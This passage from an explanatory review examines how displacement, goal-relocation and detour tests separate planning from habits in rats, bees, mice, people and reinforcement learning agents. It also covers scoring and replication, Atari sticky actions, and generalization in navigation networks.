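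In the goal relocation test, the reward moves from B to A, which is four steps to the left of C. Before the test, the experimenter places the agent at A, where it receives the reward, and at B, where it finds nothing. This changes none of the Q-learning entries at C, so the Q-learning agent still goes to B. The agent with stored coordinates replaces B's coordinates with A's and goes to A, and the planner searches for A. The successor agent that explored at random also goes to A, because its table contains expected visits to every square. A successor agent that learned its table on efficient runs to B can't do this, because none of those runs passed through the corner at A unless they started there, so all the other squares have a value of zero.

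For the detour test, the reward returns to B and the experimenter adds a wall. The wall runs along the top of row 3 in columns 2 to 4, and down the left side of column 2 as far as row 1. The squares inside it form a dead end open only at the bottom. The shortest route from C is now three steps left, four up and one right. Before the test, the agent bumps into each part of the wall once. The trained route from A is still open, so further runs from A would not reveal the change.

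The planner removes the blocked moves from its model, searches again and takes the eight-step route. The other three agents end up just below B, on the wrong side of the wall. The Q-learning agent may go left at first, but at (2,0) its table still gives 0.73 for going up and 0.59 for going left, so it enters the dead end there if it hasn't already. The agent with stored coordinates does the same, because going left from (2,0) would take it further from B. The successor agent goes up from C immediately, because bumping into the wall changed only the rows for squares next to the wall.

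| Agent | New start at C | Start at C, reward moved to A | Start at C, wall added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memorised action sequence | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Q-learning, trained route only | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Q-learning, many starts | Passes | Fails | Fails |
| Stored coordinates | Passes | Passes | Fails |
| Successor representation, learned on runs to B from many starts | Passes | Fails | Fails |
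| Successor representation, learned by random exploration | Passes | Passes | Fails |
| Planner, model of the trained route only | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Planner, model of the whole grid | Passes | Passes | Passes |

A new start alone therefore provides little evidence about whether an agent plans. Moving the reward rules out more of the alternatives, but in this grid only the wall distinguishes the planner from all of them. The failures also have different causes. The Q-learning agent that trained only on the route and the planner with a strip map behave identically at C, although only the planner has a transition model.

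Russek and colleagues got the same result when they simulated a detour. Their successor agent learned about a new barrier by being placed next to it, but still headed for the barrier from the start point, while a full planner took the detour. They also looked for learning rates and similar settings that would let the successor agent pass, and found none.

Richard Sutton proposed a scheme called Dyna, in which the agent replays stored or imagined steps between runs and updates its values as if it had taken them. With enough replay, it can choose as well as a planner without searching at the moment of choice. Passing the detour test therefore shows that the agent used information about transitions, but it may have done so during a rest before the test. If there is too little time for replay, a Dyna agent falls back on ordinary Q-learning.

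### Modelling the plus-maze probe

In the grid, the starting square and the squares around it could all be unfamiliar, but in the plus-maze, a rat that starts from the south arm soon reaches a junction it has visited many times. If it has learned to go west there, it will reach the food without predicting where a turn leads and without any training from C.

Khamassi and Humphries (2012), in *Integrating cortico-limbic-basal ganglia architectures*, call this kind of habit a "place-recognition triggered response". They argue that psychologists have merged two separate distinctions. An agent may use information about places or cues, and in either case it may have a model of its actions' consequences or only a stored response. A rat that goes to the food from C is a place learner in the traditional sense, but it may still be acting out of habit.

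Geerts and colleagues built a model that combines a successor representation of places with a Q-learning table whose inputs are landmarks ahead of the animal, behind it and to either side. They identify the successor table with the hippocampus and the Q-learning table with the dorsolateral striatum, a region associated with habits. Both parts assign a value to each action, and the model takes a weighted average. If $P$ is the weight on the successor representation, it changes according to

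$$\frac{dP}{dt} = \alpha(\chi_Q)(1-P) - \beta(\chi_M)P$$

Here $\chi_Q$ and $\chi_M$ are the reliabilities of the Q-learning table and the successor table. A table's reliability is high when its recent prediction errors are small. The rate $\alpha$ shifts weight towards the successor table and falls as the Q-learning table becomes more reliable. The rate $\beta$ shifts weight towards the Q-learning table and falls as the successor table becomes more reliable.

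In Packard and McGaugh's plus-maze experiment, most rats went to the trained place in a probe on day 8 and repeated the trained turn in a probe on day 16. The model chooses the place early in a simulation of this experiment because the rats had explored the maze without food before training, which makes the simulated successor table reliable from the beginning. With training, the Q-learning table gets better at predicting reward, and the model switches to repeating the turn.

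Packard and McGaugh had also injected an anaesthetic into either the hippocampus or the dorsal striatum. Rats with an inactivated hippocampus tended to repeat the trained turn even on day 8, and rats with an inactivated dorsal striatum still went to the place on day 16. The model reproduces both results when one of its parts is partly switched off. This suggests that well-trained rats that repeat the turn may still have the information needed to go to the place.

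Geerts and colleagues took the settings for the balance between the two parts from an earlier study of people, rather than simply tuning them to the rats. But the late switch depends partly on a built-in bias towards the part that needs less computation. They also acknowledge that a full planner would explain the hippocampal results equally well. This is expected, because in the grid a planner and a successor agent do the same thing from a new start.

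Geerts and colleagues describe a study in which rats that had eaten their fill beforehand, making the food less valuable to them, switched from going to the place to making the turn. Their model explains this because its successor part multiplies expected visits by the current reward, while its Q-learning part keeps the old values it stored.

Another experiment is harder to reconcile with the model. Khamassi and Humphries report that De Leonibus and colleagues trained rats for either 26 or 61 days and selected those that repeated the turn in a first probe. They then made some of these rats ill after they ate the food. In a second probe, the rats trained for 26 days repeated the turn much less often than before, while those trained for 61 days kept repeating it. After 26 days, the turn apparently still depended on the value of the food, so it was not yet a pure habit. In the model, a loss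 of appetite should weaken the preference for the place but not the turn.

### Rats and people in a maze with changing barriers

The agents in the grid differ most when walls change, so we should learn more about what animals do from an experiment with many different walls. *Predictive maps in rats and humans for spatial navigation* (de Cothi, Nyberg and colleagues, 2022) reports one with nine rats and 18 people. The rats' maze was a platform two metres square, made of 100 removable tiles, with chocolate milk at one unmarked tile. A black sheet on one side was the only fixed landmark. The people wore headsets and moved through a virtual copy, where fog hid everything except the neighbouring tiles and the landmark.

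The rats trained on the complete platform, from starts that eventually varied at random, until they ran directly to the goal on at least 90% of trials. The experimenters then removed tiles to create 25 successive layouts, many with dead ends. The rats had ten trials on each layout, each from a different start and with a limit of 45 seconds. The missing tiles posed a problem for a Q-learning agent, but a new start alone would not have, because training had covered so many starts.

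The researchers compared rats and people with a Q-learning agent, a successor agent and a planner. All three agents began with the best values for the complete platform. The researchers took each agent along the path that a rat or person had followed and calculated how probable each choice was given the agent's values. The best fit was the agent that gave the whole path the highest probability.

The successor agent fit best on 70% of the human trials and 60% of the rat trials. Across all trials, the natural log of the likelihood ratio favouring it over the planner was 538 for people and 225 for rats. Against the Q-learning agent, it was 1,911 for people and 842 for rats.

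When the agents ran freely, the planner reached the goal most often, and in the first five trials of a layout it did better than the rats and the people. The Q-learning agent did worst, and its performance declined over the ten trials as the starts required longer routes. The agent that performed best was not the one that behaved most like the animals, so judging by success rates alone would have favored the wrong model. People did show some signs of planning. Their paths were closer to the planner's than to the successor agent's in the first five trials of a layout, but this reversed in later trials.

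de Cothi and colleagues conclude that both species use a predictive map, but their comparison may favour the successor representation. A successor table depends on the policy that produced it, and this one learned from each animal's own earlier paths. The rats spent a lot of time near the edge of the platform, perhaps for safety, and a table of expected visits absorbs such preferences. The planner learned only which tiles were present, and always valued the shortest route. A rat that planned its routes but preferred to stay near the edge could therefore look more like a successor agent than a planner. None of the agents used replay, either, which might have helped the Q-learning and successor agents to adapt.

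The result for people also depends on the task. In *The detour problem in a stochastic environment* (Fakhari, Khodadadi and Busemeyer, 2017), people learned to cross a 4-by-7 grid with hidden obstacles and penalties. The start and goal changed from trial to trial during learning. In about a third of the later test trials, the experimenters blocked the best route, so people had to find the next best one, which was not always the shortest. Of 12 models, one that learned the transitions and planned with them best explained people's choices.

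The two studies differ in ways that could explain this. The goal never moved in the tile maze, but Fakhari and colleagues changed it constantly, and a successor table learned on the way to one goal is of limited use for another. Their grid was also much smaller, so planning requires less computation, and they told people in advance that an accident might block a route.

Comparisons of this kind can only pick the best model on the list. In *Simple Plans or Sophisticated Habits?*, simulated agents without a transition model performed a well-known two-step choice task that researchers often use to detect planning. Agents that could take into account where they had last found a reward behaved much like planners, although they never looked ahead.

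## Choosing the new start and scoring the result

A new start is useful only if the rival explanations predict that the agent will go to different places from it. Several well-known animal experiments did not meet this condition, and a test of a trained network can go wrong in most of the same ways.

### Place or direction

When a rat in the plus-maze starts from the opposite arm and runs to the old food arm, it may only be running in the same compass direction as before. Critics raised this objection about Tolman's place group. In 1949 Blodgett, McCutchan and Mathews separated place from direction by moving the maze as well as the rat.

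Suppose a rat starts at the south end of a T-maze, runs north, turns right and finds food at the end of the east arm. The experimenter then slides the whole maze east by two arm lengths, so that the end of the west arm lies where the food used to be. Turning right still takes the rat east, the same compass direction as before, but it has to turn left to reach the old food location. The experimenter can also start the rat from the opposite side of the shifted maze, or move the maze and turn it by 90 degrees so that its arms run north and south.

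Whyte used all these arrangements as probes on 33 rats in a water-filled T-maze with a platform hidden just below the surface. Each rat learned to make one turn from one start, and had a probe after 16 training trials and another after 64. The table shows where each rule would take a rat trained as described above and how many rats went to the old place first.

| Probe | Same turn | Same direction | Same place | Old place first, after 16 trials | Old place first, after 64 trials |
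|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start from the opposite arm | West | East | East | 2 of 8 | 7 of 8 |
| Maze shifted sideways | East | East | West | 4 of 8 | 0 of 8 |
| Maze shifted, start from the opposite side | West | East | West | 6 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| Maze moved and turned 90 degrees | North | No such arm | South | 1 of 9 | 0 of 9 |

After 64 trials, seven of the eight rats in the usual probe went to the arm where the platform had been. They had probably kept to the direction they took in training, though this probe alone would suggest that they had learned the place. None of the eight rats with the same training went to the old place when the maze was shifted. When no arm lay in the old direction, all nine rats repeated the turn they had made in training.

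Blodgett's team moved the maze during training rather than in a probe, so that in some groups only one rule reliably led to food. According to Hamilton, Akers and colleagues (2008) in *The Relative Influence of Place and Direction in the Morris Water Task*, the rats made the most errors when only the food's place stayed the same, and the fewest when a single turn or direction always led to food.

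Rats in an open pool behave similarly. In the Morris water task, a rat swims from various points at the edge of a round pool to a platform hidden under opaque water. Psychologists have often taken its direct path as a sign that it knows where in the room the platform is. Hamilton and colleagues trained 16 rats in a pool 1.5 metres across, and for eight of them moved the pool by half its width before each probe. In all four probes, the last after 240 training trials, all eight swam first to where the platform would have been if it had moved with the pool. The other eight, whose pool was not moved, went to the platform's true place in the room. In a later experiment, the team filled the pool to the top, which almost removed the wall as a cue, and the rats modestly preferred the true place.

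A rat in a shifted maze may also be unaware that anything has changed, since it still faces north and sees much the same side of the room. Whyte's second experiment supports this. She kept the platform in one place in the room throughout training, but alternated the maze between two positions. Only one of eight rats learned to find the platform reliably within 136 trials when the positions were side by side, but all eight did when one position was at a right angle to the other. So a rat that repeats its turn in the shifted maze may have no map, or it may have a map and believe that it is still at A. But when the maze positions are at right angles in training, a rat could succeed without a map by learning two habits, such as turning right when it sets off north and left when it sets off west.

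Even a well-designed conflict between two rules shows only which one the agent follows. Gibson and Shettleworth (2005), in *Place versus response learning revisited*, trained rats on a radial maze, whose arms spread out like spokes, and then rearranged it to test place and response learning separately. Well-trained rats showed strong learning of both kinds. Where possible, the experimenter should add a probe in which knowing the goal's place helps the agent reach it, but repeating the old turn or direction does not.

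### A goal or landmark in view

An agent may also head for B from C because it can see B or something familiar next to it. This was a concern with the lamp in the sunburst maze, but a long dispute about honeybees better shows how to deal with it.

In 1986 the biologist James Gould reported that bees had something like a map of their territory. *How honeybees find a place* (Cheng, 2000) describes his experiment. Gould trained bees to fly from their hive to one of two feeding sites, which lay in different directions. He caught bees as they set out for one site, carried them in a dark container to the other, and released them there. They flew towards the site they had been heading for. In the displacement test, the hive is A, the intended feeding site is B and the release site is C.

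Dyer repeated the experiment in 1991 in a place where one feeding site was up a hill from the other. Landmarks near the lower site were visible from the upper one, but nothing near the upper site was visible from the lower one. Bees released at the upper site headed for the lower one, as Gould would have predicted. Bees released at the lower site instead flew home or kept to the compass course they had been on when Dyer caught them, which now took them to the wrong place.

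A map of the hive and the two sites should work in both directions, so the asymmetry favours the view that bees steer by what they can see. It isn't quite conclusive, because a bee with a map would also need landmarks to work out where it was, and the bees at the lower site may have had too few. But Gould's result could now be explained without a map, and other groups failed to replicate it. By 2000 the prevailing view, as Cheng described it, was that bees learn a number of routes, each consisting of a direction and a distance, and do not compute new routes between known points.

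The leaders of the two camps in this dispute, Rüdiger Wehner and Randolf Menzel, had the same mentor and agreed in 1990 that neither ants nor honeybees had a cognitive map, according to *The cognitive map debate in insects* (Dhein, 2023). Menzel later changed his mind. In *Navigation and dance communication in honeybees* (Menzel, 2023), he uses radar tracks of flying bees to argue that their memories of the landscape form a network of locations. Dhein thinks the camps largely agree about what a map would be and differ more in their aims, their methods and the animals they prefer to study.

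Wehner's side explains new short cuts by path integration, in which an animal uses its own movements to keep track of how far it has gone and in which direction. In *Vector-based navigation in desert ants*, ants walked through channels that hid every landmark they might have known, yet they still took new short cuts between feeding places. Patel, Roberts and colleagues (2024), in *Parallel vector memories in the brain of a bee*, found that walking bumblebees can store several of these distance and direction estimates, or vectors, in long-term memory and recall them later at a familiar location, which they regard as a plausible basis for short cuts in bees. Hiding every landmark therefore rules out approach to a visible cue, but the agent may still be adding and subtracting vectors.

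In the most recent honeybee experiment, *Honeybees express foodward flight vectors after a detour*, Hadjitofi, Messerich and colleagues (2025) trained bees to fly 12.4 metres to a feeder in a tunnel whose patterned walls made the distance seem much longer to them. The team then caught bees leaving the hive and forced them to detour through a two-metre tunnel that pointed up to 45 degrees away from the food. When the bees came out, they turned back towards where the food should have been. They left the camera's view in less than a second on average, so they had little time to look for landmarks. Their bearings centred on the right direction but varied widely between bees.

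Here again, place and direction are hard to separate. After a 45-degree detour, a bee resuming its old compass course would turn by 45 degrees, and one aiming at the food itself would turn by 52. The bearings were so scattered that the two strategies couldn't be distinguished from the overall distribution. A longer or sharper detour would have separated the predictions further, but when Hadjitofi and colleagues tried angles of 60 and 90 degrees, many bees refused to fly through the tunnel.

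Dyer's method is the easiest of these to copy. The experimenter trains some agents to go to one site and others to go to a second, swaps their starts, and makes sure the view is open in only one direction. If the agents succeed only in that direction, they don't need a map to do it.

### Position relative to the entrance

An animal that learns from a single entrance may remember the goal's position relative to that entrance. If so, it will look for the goal in a different place when the start changes. Xu, Girardi-Schappo and colleagues (2024), in *Shortcutting from self-motion signals reveals a cognitive map in mice*, trained mice to find food in one of 100 holes in the floor of a round arena 120 cm across. Each mouse entered directly from its home cage, without being handled. When the cage was always at the same entrance, the mice learned quickly, and by the fourteenth trial their average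 path was 1.4 times as long as the direct line.

The team then moved the cage, with the mouse inside, around the arena and ran a probe without food. They tested three groups of eight mice, one for each rotation (90 degrees either way, or 180). All three groups searched in the same position relative to the new entrance as the food had been relative to the old one. If the food had been 70 cm ahead and 30 cm to the left, they went 70 cm ahead and 30 cm to the left. Two of the groups ignored large black shapes on the walls that could have guided them to the food's original location.

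The mice were not replaying a memorised sequence of movements, because their individual paths varied a good deal. An experimenter who recorded only whether they went to the true place would have missed this, counted the result as a failure, and might have put it down to such a sequence. Another experiment suggests that the mice knew more than one route. Eight mice learned to find food in one hole and then, after the team moved the food, in a second. In a probe with both holes empty, five of them went to the second hole and from there to the first, although no run in that direction had ever earned them food. Three of the five had sometimes run between the holes in the opposite direction during training, so the short cut was not entirely new to those three. When the team repeated the experiment with other mice and moved the cage to the opposite side for the probe, the mice went from the equivalent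 of the second hole to the equivalent of the first.

Xu and colleagues conclude that the mice built a cognitive map from their own movements and anchored it to the entrance. Krishnan and Cowan (2024), in *Building a cognitive map through self-motion*, also stress that such a map depends on a fixed relation between the start and the goal. If that is right, the mice had no reason to suspect they were anywhere but A. The displacement test assumes the agent can find out where it is, and these mice apparently could not, or did not try.

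Another group of eight mice illustrates how to check that assumption. Their cage moved to a different entrance on every trial, so they could locate the food only by the shapes on the walls. They never learned to do this. In a probe they spent 29% of their time in the quarter of the arena that had held the food, compared with 25% expected by chance and 44% for mice with a fixed entrance. Xu and colleagues suspect that the shapes were not striking enough, or that earlier training without landmarks had taught the mice to ignore them.

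It would be sensible to train a group of agents that start from everywhere before running any displacement test. If these agents can't learn to find B, the surroundings don't give them enough information, and the experimenter can't tell from a failure from C what the other agents have learned. The experimenter should also work out where B would be if it had moved with the start, and record visits to that spot as a separate outcome.

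### Choosing a start for a trained network

An experimenter can usually log every state a network meets in training and check whether C is among them, but often has to guess what an animal has already seen. Scientific American's *Rats, Bees, and Brains* describes two experiments in which performance from a new start depended on what training had covered. In one, from 1991, researchers closed off part of a water maze during training, and rats that later started there did far worse than they did from familiar parts. In the other, from 1997, bees that had flown all over an arena found hidden food from any side, while bees that had practised a single approach took much longer from a new release point.

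The article's conclusion that neither species has a cognitive map goes too far, because a planner that has never seen part of the maze can't plan a route through it either. A start that is completely outside the training coverage tests whether the agent can extrapolate. To test whether it can use what it knows about the layout, the experimenter has to let it explore the area around C without rewarding it for a run from there. C is then inside the training coverage, but the route from C to B is still new.

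The exploration should come before the agent has found any reward. Otherwise a Q-learning agent could spread values from the trained route back to C and form a habit there, even without a reward on a run that began at C.

Holding out a whole region around C is safer than leaving out only C itself, because a neural network tends to respond in similar ways to similar inputs. If training included the squares next to C, the network may do the right thing at C by treating it as one of them. The experimenter should also check that training did not cover C indirectly. Some training programs flip or shift images to produce more data, and a flipped view from A could look just like the view from C.

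Appearance can also make an agent fail even if it has learned the layout. If C and A produce the same observation, a network without memory has to treat them alike, much like a rat that can't tell that its maze has moved. If C looks unlike anything in training, the network may fail because, for example, it can't recognise walls and doors in the new lighting. Two extra probes can detect this second problem. One starts the agent at A with the lighting or colours found at C. The other starts it at C with an easy task, such as moving to a marker in plain view. If the agent fails either probe, it has a problem with seeing or moving, so its failure to reach B from C is hard to interpret.

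For a network with memory, the experimenter also has to decide what it remembers when it starts at C. They can clear its memory, as at the start of an ordinary run, or move it halfway through a run, so that it still has a record of setting out from A. A network moved during a run is in much the same position as Gould's bees, and it may continue the rest of its journey from the wrong place. Both tests can be useful, but an agent could pass one and fail the other.

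B has to be reachable from C within the time limit. This is easy to overlook in a game with one-way doors or a key that the agent must pick up first. In a small environment, an exhaustive search will find the length of the shortest route. C should also be a state that the environment could actually produce. If the agent starts behind a locked door and the only key is on the other side, its memory and surroundings contradict each other, and it's unclear what a good world model would predict.

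Distance from the trained route matters because an agent that starts one step away can get back onto it by chance and then repeat what it learned. The experimenter can count the steps from C to the nearest trained state and test several starts at increasing distances. It also helps to choose starts from which the shortest route to B stays off the trained route until the end, because an agent that takes such a route can't be following its old habits for most of the way.

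### Counting successes

In a maze with two arms, an agent that chooses at random is right half the time. In the sunburst maze, with 12 paths in the final count, it would be right one time in 12. This changes how many animals an experimenter needs. If seven of eight rats choose the correct one of two arms, the probability of doing at least that well by luck is $9/256$, or about 3.5%. With 12 paths, only three of eight rats need to choose the correct one for a similar result:

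$$1-\sum_{k=0}^{2}\binom{8}{k}\left(\frac{1}{12}\right)^{k}\left(\frac{11}{12}\right)^{8-k}\approx 0.024$$

More options also make it easier to see what the unsuccessful agents were doing. But the calculation assumes that an agent with no knowledge of the goal would take every path equally often, and real animals don't. Duvelle and Grieves describe a simplified sunburst maze in which untrained rats preferred the outermost paths, apparently because these were the darkest. When another experimenter moved the light around the maze, the rats kept choosing the outer path that led away from it.

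A better baseline comes from agents that know nothing about B. These can be untrained animals, but it is usually better to train a second group to go from A to a different goal, as Ritchie did, because those agents have also learned to run the maze and formed habits. If they go from C to B as often as the main group does, knowledge of B can't be the reason the main group goes there.

The experimenter also has to define a choice before seeing the results. Tolman's group counted a choice only when a rat reached the end of a 1.83-metre path, while Dawson, in a later replication, counted one after 30 cm. Under the stricter rule, a rat can explore for a long time before its choice counts, which makes that choice weaker evidence than a correct first move. Duvelle and Grieves note that no rat in the original experiment chose in under 85 seconds, and every rat had tried more than one path.

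Eventual arrival is an even weaker measure. In an experiment by Muir and Taube with a smaller sunburst maze, one rat took the short cut immediately and another took it only after seven wrong choices, but both count as having arrived. Time spent near the goal can give a different result from the first choice. In the first probe with Whyte's shifted maze, four of the eight rats went to the old place first, but all eight then spent more time in the other arm. Whyte suggests that a first choice does not always reveal what an animal knows. An experimenter can report both measures if they have said in advance which one will decide the result.

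The scoring also needs a rule for agents that make no choice. In one of Birch and Korn's experiments, 53% of the rats never committed to a path. If the experimenter excludes them, the success rate describes only the 47% that were bold enough to commit to one.

The last decision is what to count as one subject. Muir and Taube ran 16 test sessions with only four rats, and the rats chose the short cut once. Sixteen sessions with four rats provide less information about rats in general than one session each with 16 rats. This problem is much worse with networks, because a trained network can run from C thousands of times with very little compute. All those episodes come from one set of learned weights, so they correspond to repeated tests of a single rat.

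Two networks with identical designs and training data can end up with different policies if their initial weights or the order of their experiences differ. The unit of replication should therefore be the training run, with a new random initialisation each time. If an experimenter trains $k$ networks and tests each one $m$ times, the variance of the average success rate is

$$\frac{\sigma_b^2}{k}+\frac{\sigma_w^2}{km}$$

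where $\sigma_b^2$ is the variance between networks and $\sigma_w^2$ the variance between episodes of the same network. More episodes shrink only the second term. If the networks differ a lot, the only remedy is to train more of them.

### A worked example

Suppose an experimenter tests networks on the five-by-five grid, with A at (0,0), B at (2,4) and C at (4,0). The networks observe their own coordinates, so no two squares look alike. Each network first wanders over the whole grid without reward. It then runs the trained route from A to B until it makes no mistakes. Its memory starts empty on every run, including the probe.

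C is four steps from A, the nearest square on the trained route. All 15 shortest routes from C to B stay in the three right-hand columns and meet the trained route only at B. A network that repeats its old moves will end at (4,4). One that goes back to the left-hand column and follows the trained route from there needs ten steps to reach B, and one that goes directly needs six. The experimenter therefore counts a probe as a success only if the network reaches B in six steps.

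The 0.4% success rate of an agent that picks every move at random is too low a baseline. A network with no information about B's location would succeed in $15/2^6$, or 23%, of probes if it moved only up or left and chose between them with equal probability. So the experimenter also trains control networks with a reward at (3,3), which, like B, is six steps from A. These networks learn to go up and then right without learning anything about B.

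The experimenter trains ten networks of each kind and runs each one 100 times from C. Seven of the main group reach B in six steps every time, and the other three never do. Only one of the ten controls reaches B in six steps every time, and the rest never do. Treating the main group's 1,000 episodes as independent would give a 95% confidence interval of about 67% to 73% around its 70% success rate. With the ten training runs as the unit, the interval is about 35% to 93%. The difference between seven in ten and one in ten is still unlikely to be luck (p ≈ 0.02 by Fisher's exact test, which compares two proportions in small samples).

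Two of the three networks that fail end at (4,4), as a network repeating its old moves would. The third goes left along the bottom row to A and reaches B after ten steps, so an experimenter who recorded only arrival would have counted it as a success.

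## Results from reinforcement learning agents and robots

Machine learning researchers encountered the fixed-start problem in Atari games. Researchers have tested agents in hundreds of papers using the Arcade Learning Environment, software that lets a program play games for the Atari 2600 console. In the original version, a game always began in the same state and the same actions always had the same results, so an agent could get a high score by replaying a memorised action sequence.

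People playing on the console could not do this so easily because, unlike a program, they could not start at exactly the same moment every time. *The Impact of Determinism on Learning Atari 2600 Games* (Hausknecht and Stone, 2015) explains that the Atari had no source of random numbers, so programmers often kept a number generator running during the title screen and relied on the player's unpredictable delay before starting.

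### Programs that replay their moves

*Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (Machado, Bellemare and colleagues, 2017) describes a program called the Brute that exploits the determinism of Atari games. It stores every sequence of actions and screens it has encountered, follows the highest-scoring sequence so far, and occasionally tries a random action to find a better sequence. In an earlier evaluation, it outscored the best learning method of the time in 45 of 55 games.

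Machado and colleagues proposed "sticky actions" to expose such programs. At every step there is a 25% chance that the game repeats the agent's previous action instead of executing the new one. A sequence that changes action 20 times then has a chance of $0.75^{20}$, or about 0.3%, of running as intended. The table shows average scores for the Brute and for a deep Q-network (DQN), which uses a neural network in place of Q-learning's table of action values.

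| Game | Brute, ordinary game | Brute, sticky actions | DQN, ordinary game | DQN, sticky actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 6,909 | 308 | 3,501 | 3,123 |
| Beam Rider | 1,132 | 428 | 4,687 | 4,552 |
| Freeway | 1.1 | 0.0 | 32.2 | 31.6 |
| Seaquest | 621 | 81 | 1,397 | 1,431 |
| Space Invaders | 1,432 | 148 | 673 | 687 |

With sticky actions, the Brute lost most of its score in every game, while the DQN lost little or nothing. Sticky actions can therefore be used to distinguish a memorised action sequence from a policy that responds to the screen, but not a stimulus-response policy from a planner, since the DQN does well without a model of what its actions lead to.

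Other researchers changed the start instead, often by making the agent do nothing for a random number of frames before it begins to play. This changes only the start, but Machado and colleagues point out that the game is still deterministic from then on, and that programs like the Brute still do well. The Brute presumably does well because it keeps learning while researchers score it, so it can store a good sequence of actions for each start, which it could not do in a probe trial.

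Hausknecht and Stone found another drawback of testing agents from new starts. They compared two agents, both neural networks produced by an evolutionary algorithm, across 61 games. One had evolved in fully deterministic games and had memorised its moves, and the other had evolved with a small share of random actions. Adding up to 499 do-nothing steps at the start changed the memoriser's score in every game except one, in which it scored zero anyway. But the same delay also greatly lowered the other agent's scores. A low score from a new start is therefore weak evidence of a memorised sequence, because agents that respond to what they see can also fail there. Randomly repeating actions separated the two agents much better.

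A random delay at the beginning doesn't take the agent very far from its usual start. *Massively Parallel Methods for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Nair, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2015) had agents take over in the middle of a game. For each of 49 games, the researchers took 100 starting points from a human professional's play and counted only the score the agent earned after taking over. The rules and rewards stayed the same, so this test also changed only the start, although the middle of a game differs from the opening in much more than the player's position.

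On a scale where random actions score 0 and a professional player scores 100, the DQN scored lower with human starts than with do-nothing starts in 43 of the 49 games. Its score fell from 70 to about 0 in Asterix and from 43 to 7 in Alien, but only from 132 to 102 in Pong. With human starts, the DQN did worse in seven games than random actions from the same starting points, which never happened with do-nothing starts. Part of the difference may have come from the time limit, which was 30 minutes of play with human starts and five minutes otherwise.

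Nair and colleagues also trained a version of the DQN on 100 copies of each game in parallel. It beat the ordinary DQN in 41 games from human starts but in only 31 from do-nothing starts. They suggest that it handled unfamiliar states better because its training covered many more states.

### A player that stood still

It would be easier to interpret these failures if only the player's position had changed. Witty, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Measuring and Characterizing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, ran this version of the test. They first divided the states in which one might test an agent into three groups. On-policy states are those that the agent meets when it follows its own policy from the usual start. The other two groups are

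$$S_{\text{off-policy}} = S_{\text{reachable}} \setminus S_{\text{on-policy}} \qquad\qquad S_{\text{unreachable}} = S \setminus S_{\text{reachable}}$$

where $S$ contains every state that the rules of the game cover, and $S_{\text{reachable}}$ contains those that the agent could get to from the usual start under any policy at all. In the five-by-five grid, C is off-policy for an agent that always takes the trained route, because the agent could walk there but doesn't. If a one-way door kept the agent out of the right-hand column, C would be unreachable. Witty and colleagues recommend testing agents in unreachable states, because someone without the training logs can't know whether an agent once wandered into a given off-policy state by chance.

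The researchers used Amidar, a game similar to Pac-Man. The player walks along the lines of a grid, earns points for each line segment it covers for the first time, and has to avoid five enemies. The researchers wrote their own version of the game so that they could change one thing at a time, and trained a DQN from the usual start until its reward levelled off. They then started the player on a random free tile, at a safe distance from the enemies, and changed nothing else. The agent may well have visited that tile in training, but never with the enemies in their opening positions and no lines filled in.

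From these starts, the agent mostly stood still and often finished without covering a single line segment. An agent trained on random starts earned 90% as much from them as the ordinary agent did from its usual start, so the starts themselves were not too difficult.

The DQN also tended to stand still when the team left the player where it was and filled in between one and four line segments. In one example, filling a single segment cut the agent's reward by a factor of ten, even though it was now closer to completing the level. After both this change and the move to a new position, activity in the network's last layer was especially far from anything in training. The network may therefore have failed to recognise either situation at all, in which case its standing still after the move is weak evidence that it had no map of the board.

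When the team broadened the training by starting each game with 50 random actions, the agent's reward nearly doubled in all the unreachable states and from human starts. Training for longer from the usual start slightly reduced performance in the altered states, which recalls Tolman's view that too many repetitions produce a narrow strip map. *Explore-Go* (2024) explains why broader training might help even at starts the agent could never have reached. A policy trained only on states along the best routes can pick up a coincidence, such as a link between the background colour and the correct move. Training on more of the reachable states exposes it to the same correct move against many backgrounds, so it is more likely to learn to ignore the colour.

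### Habits learned from random starts

Training from random starts makes an agent more reliable, but it also makes success from a new start less informative. Lin, Yiu and Leibold (2025), in *Emergence of Spatial Representation in an Actor-Critic Agent with Hippocampus-Inspired Sequence Generator*, trained an agent with a first-person view to find an invisible reward in a virtual maze. The maze was 19 by 19 tiles, with fixed walls. Each run began at a random location at least five units from the reward. Only the start changed between runs, and every start lay within the range of starts used in training.

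After about 350 million frames, the agent found the reward reliably. From many different starts, it first went to the bottom right corner and then followed the same path to the reward, rather than heading straight there. Lin and colleagues compare this with the habitual paths of animals in familiar surroundings. One would also expect this behavior from a stimulus-response policy that had learned to reach a habitual route from anywhere in the maze.

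The team then moved the reward in one experiment and blocked the usual paths in another. The agent needed about 50 million frames of further training in each case, and about 150 million for a completely new maze. Lin and colleagues take the shorter training as a sign that the agent had learned something general about the maze and the task. That seems fair, since 50 million frames is only a seventh of the original training. But a run lasts at most 7,200 frames, so the agent still needed at least about 7,000 runs, whereas a planner with a map of the maze would only need to find the new reward or run into the new walls.

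### Agents that sense only their own movement

*Emergence of Maps in the Memories of Blind Navigation Agents* (Wijmans, Savva and colleagues, 2023) describes agents that were trained and then tested in buildings they had never been in, so they couldn't rely on habits learned for a particular building. The agents were simulated cylinders, 20 cm wide and 1.5 m tall, inside digital copies of 483 real buildings. They could move forward 25 cm, turn 10 degrees left or right, or stop. At each step, an agent received its position and heading relative to where it had started, and the coordinates of the goal, such as five metres north and two metres west. It had no vision, hearing or touch, so it could not steer toward a landmark.

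Each agent was a recurrent neural network, meaning it carried a memory from one step to the next. This memory started each run empty. Over about two billion steps of training, the agent received a reward for getting closer to the goal and a larger one for stopping there. Neither the network's design nor its rewards required it to form a map.

The team tested the agents on 1,008 runs in 18 new buildings. The agents reached the goal 95% of the time, sometimes after hundreds of steps. To measure how direct the routes were, the team used success weighted by path length (SPL):

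$$\text{SPL} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} S_i\,\frac{\ell_i}{\max(p_i,\ell_i)}$$

Here $N$ is the number of runs, $S_i$ is 1 if run $i$ succeeded and 0 if it failed, $\ell_i$ is the length of the shortest route, and $p_i$ is the length of the agent's route. The blind agents scored 62.9%. An agent programmed to head for the goal and follow any wall it hit scored 46%, even when the team specified which way it should turn at each wall.

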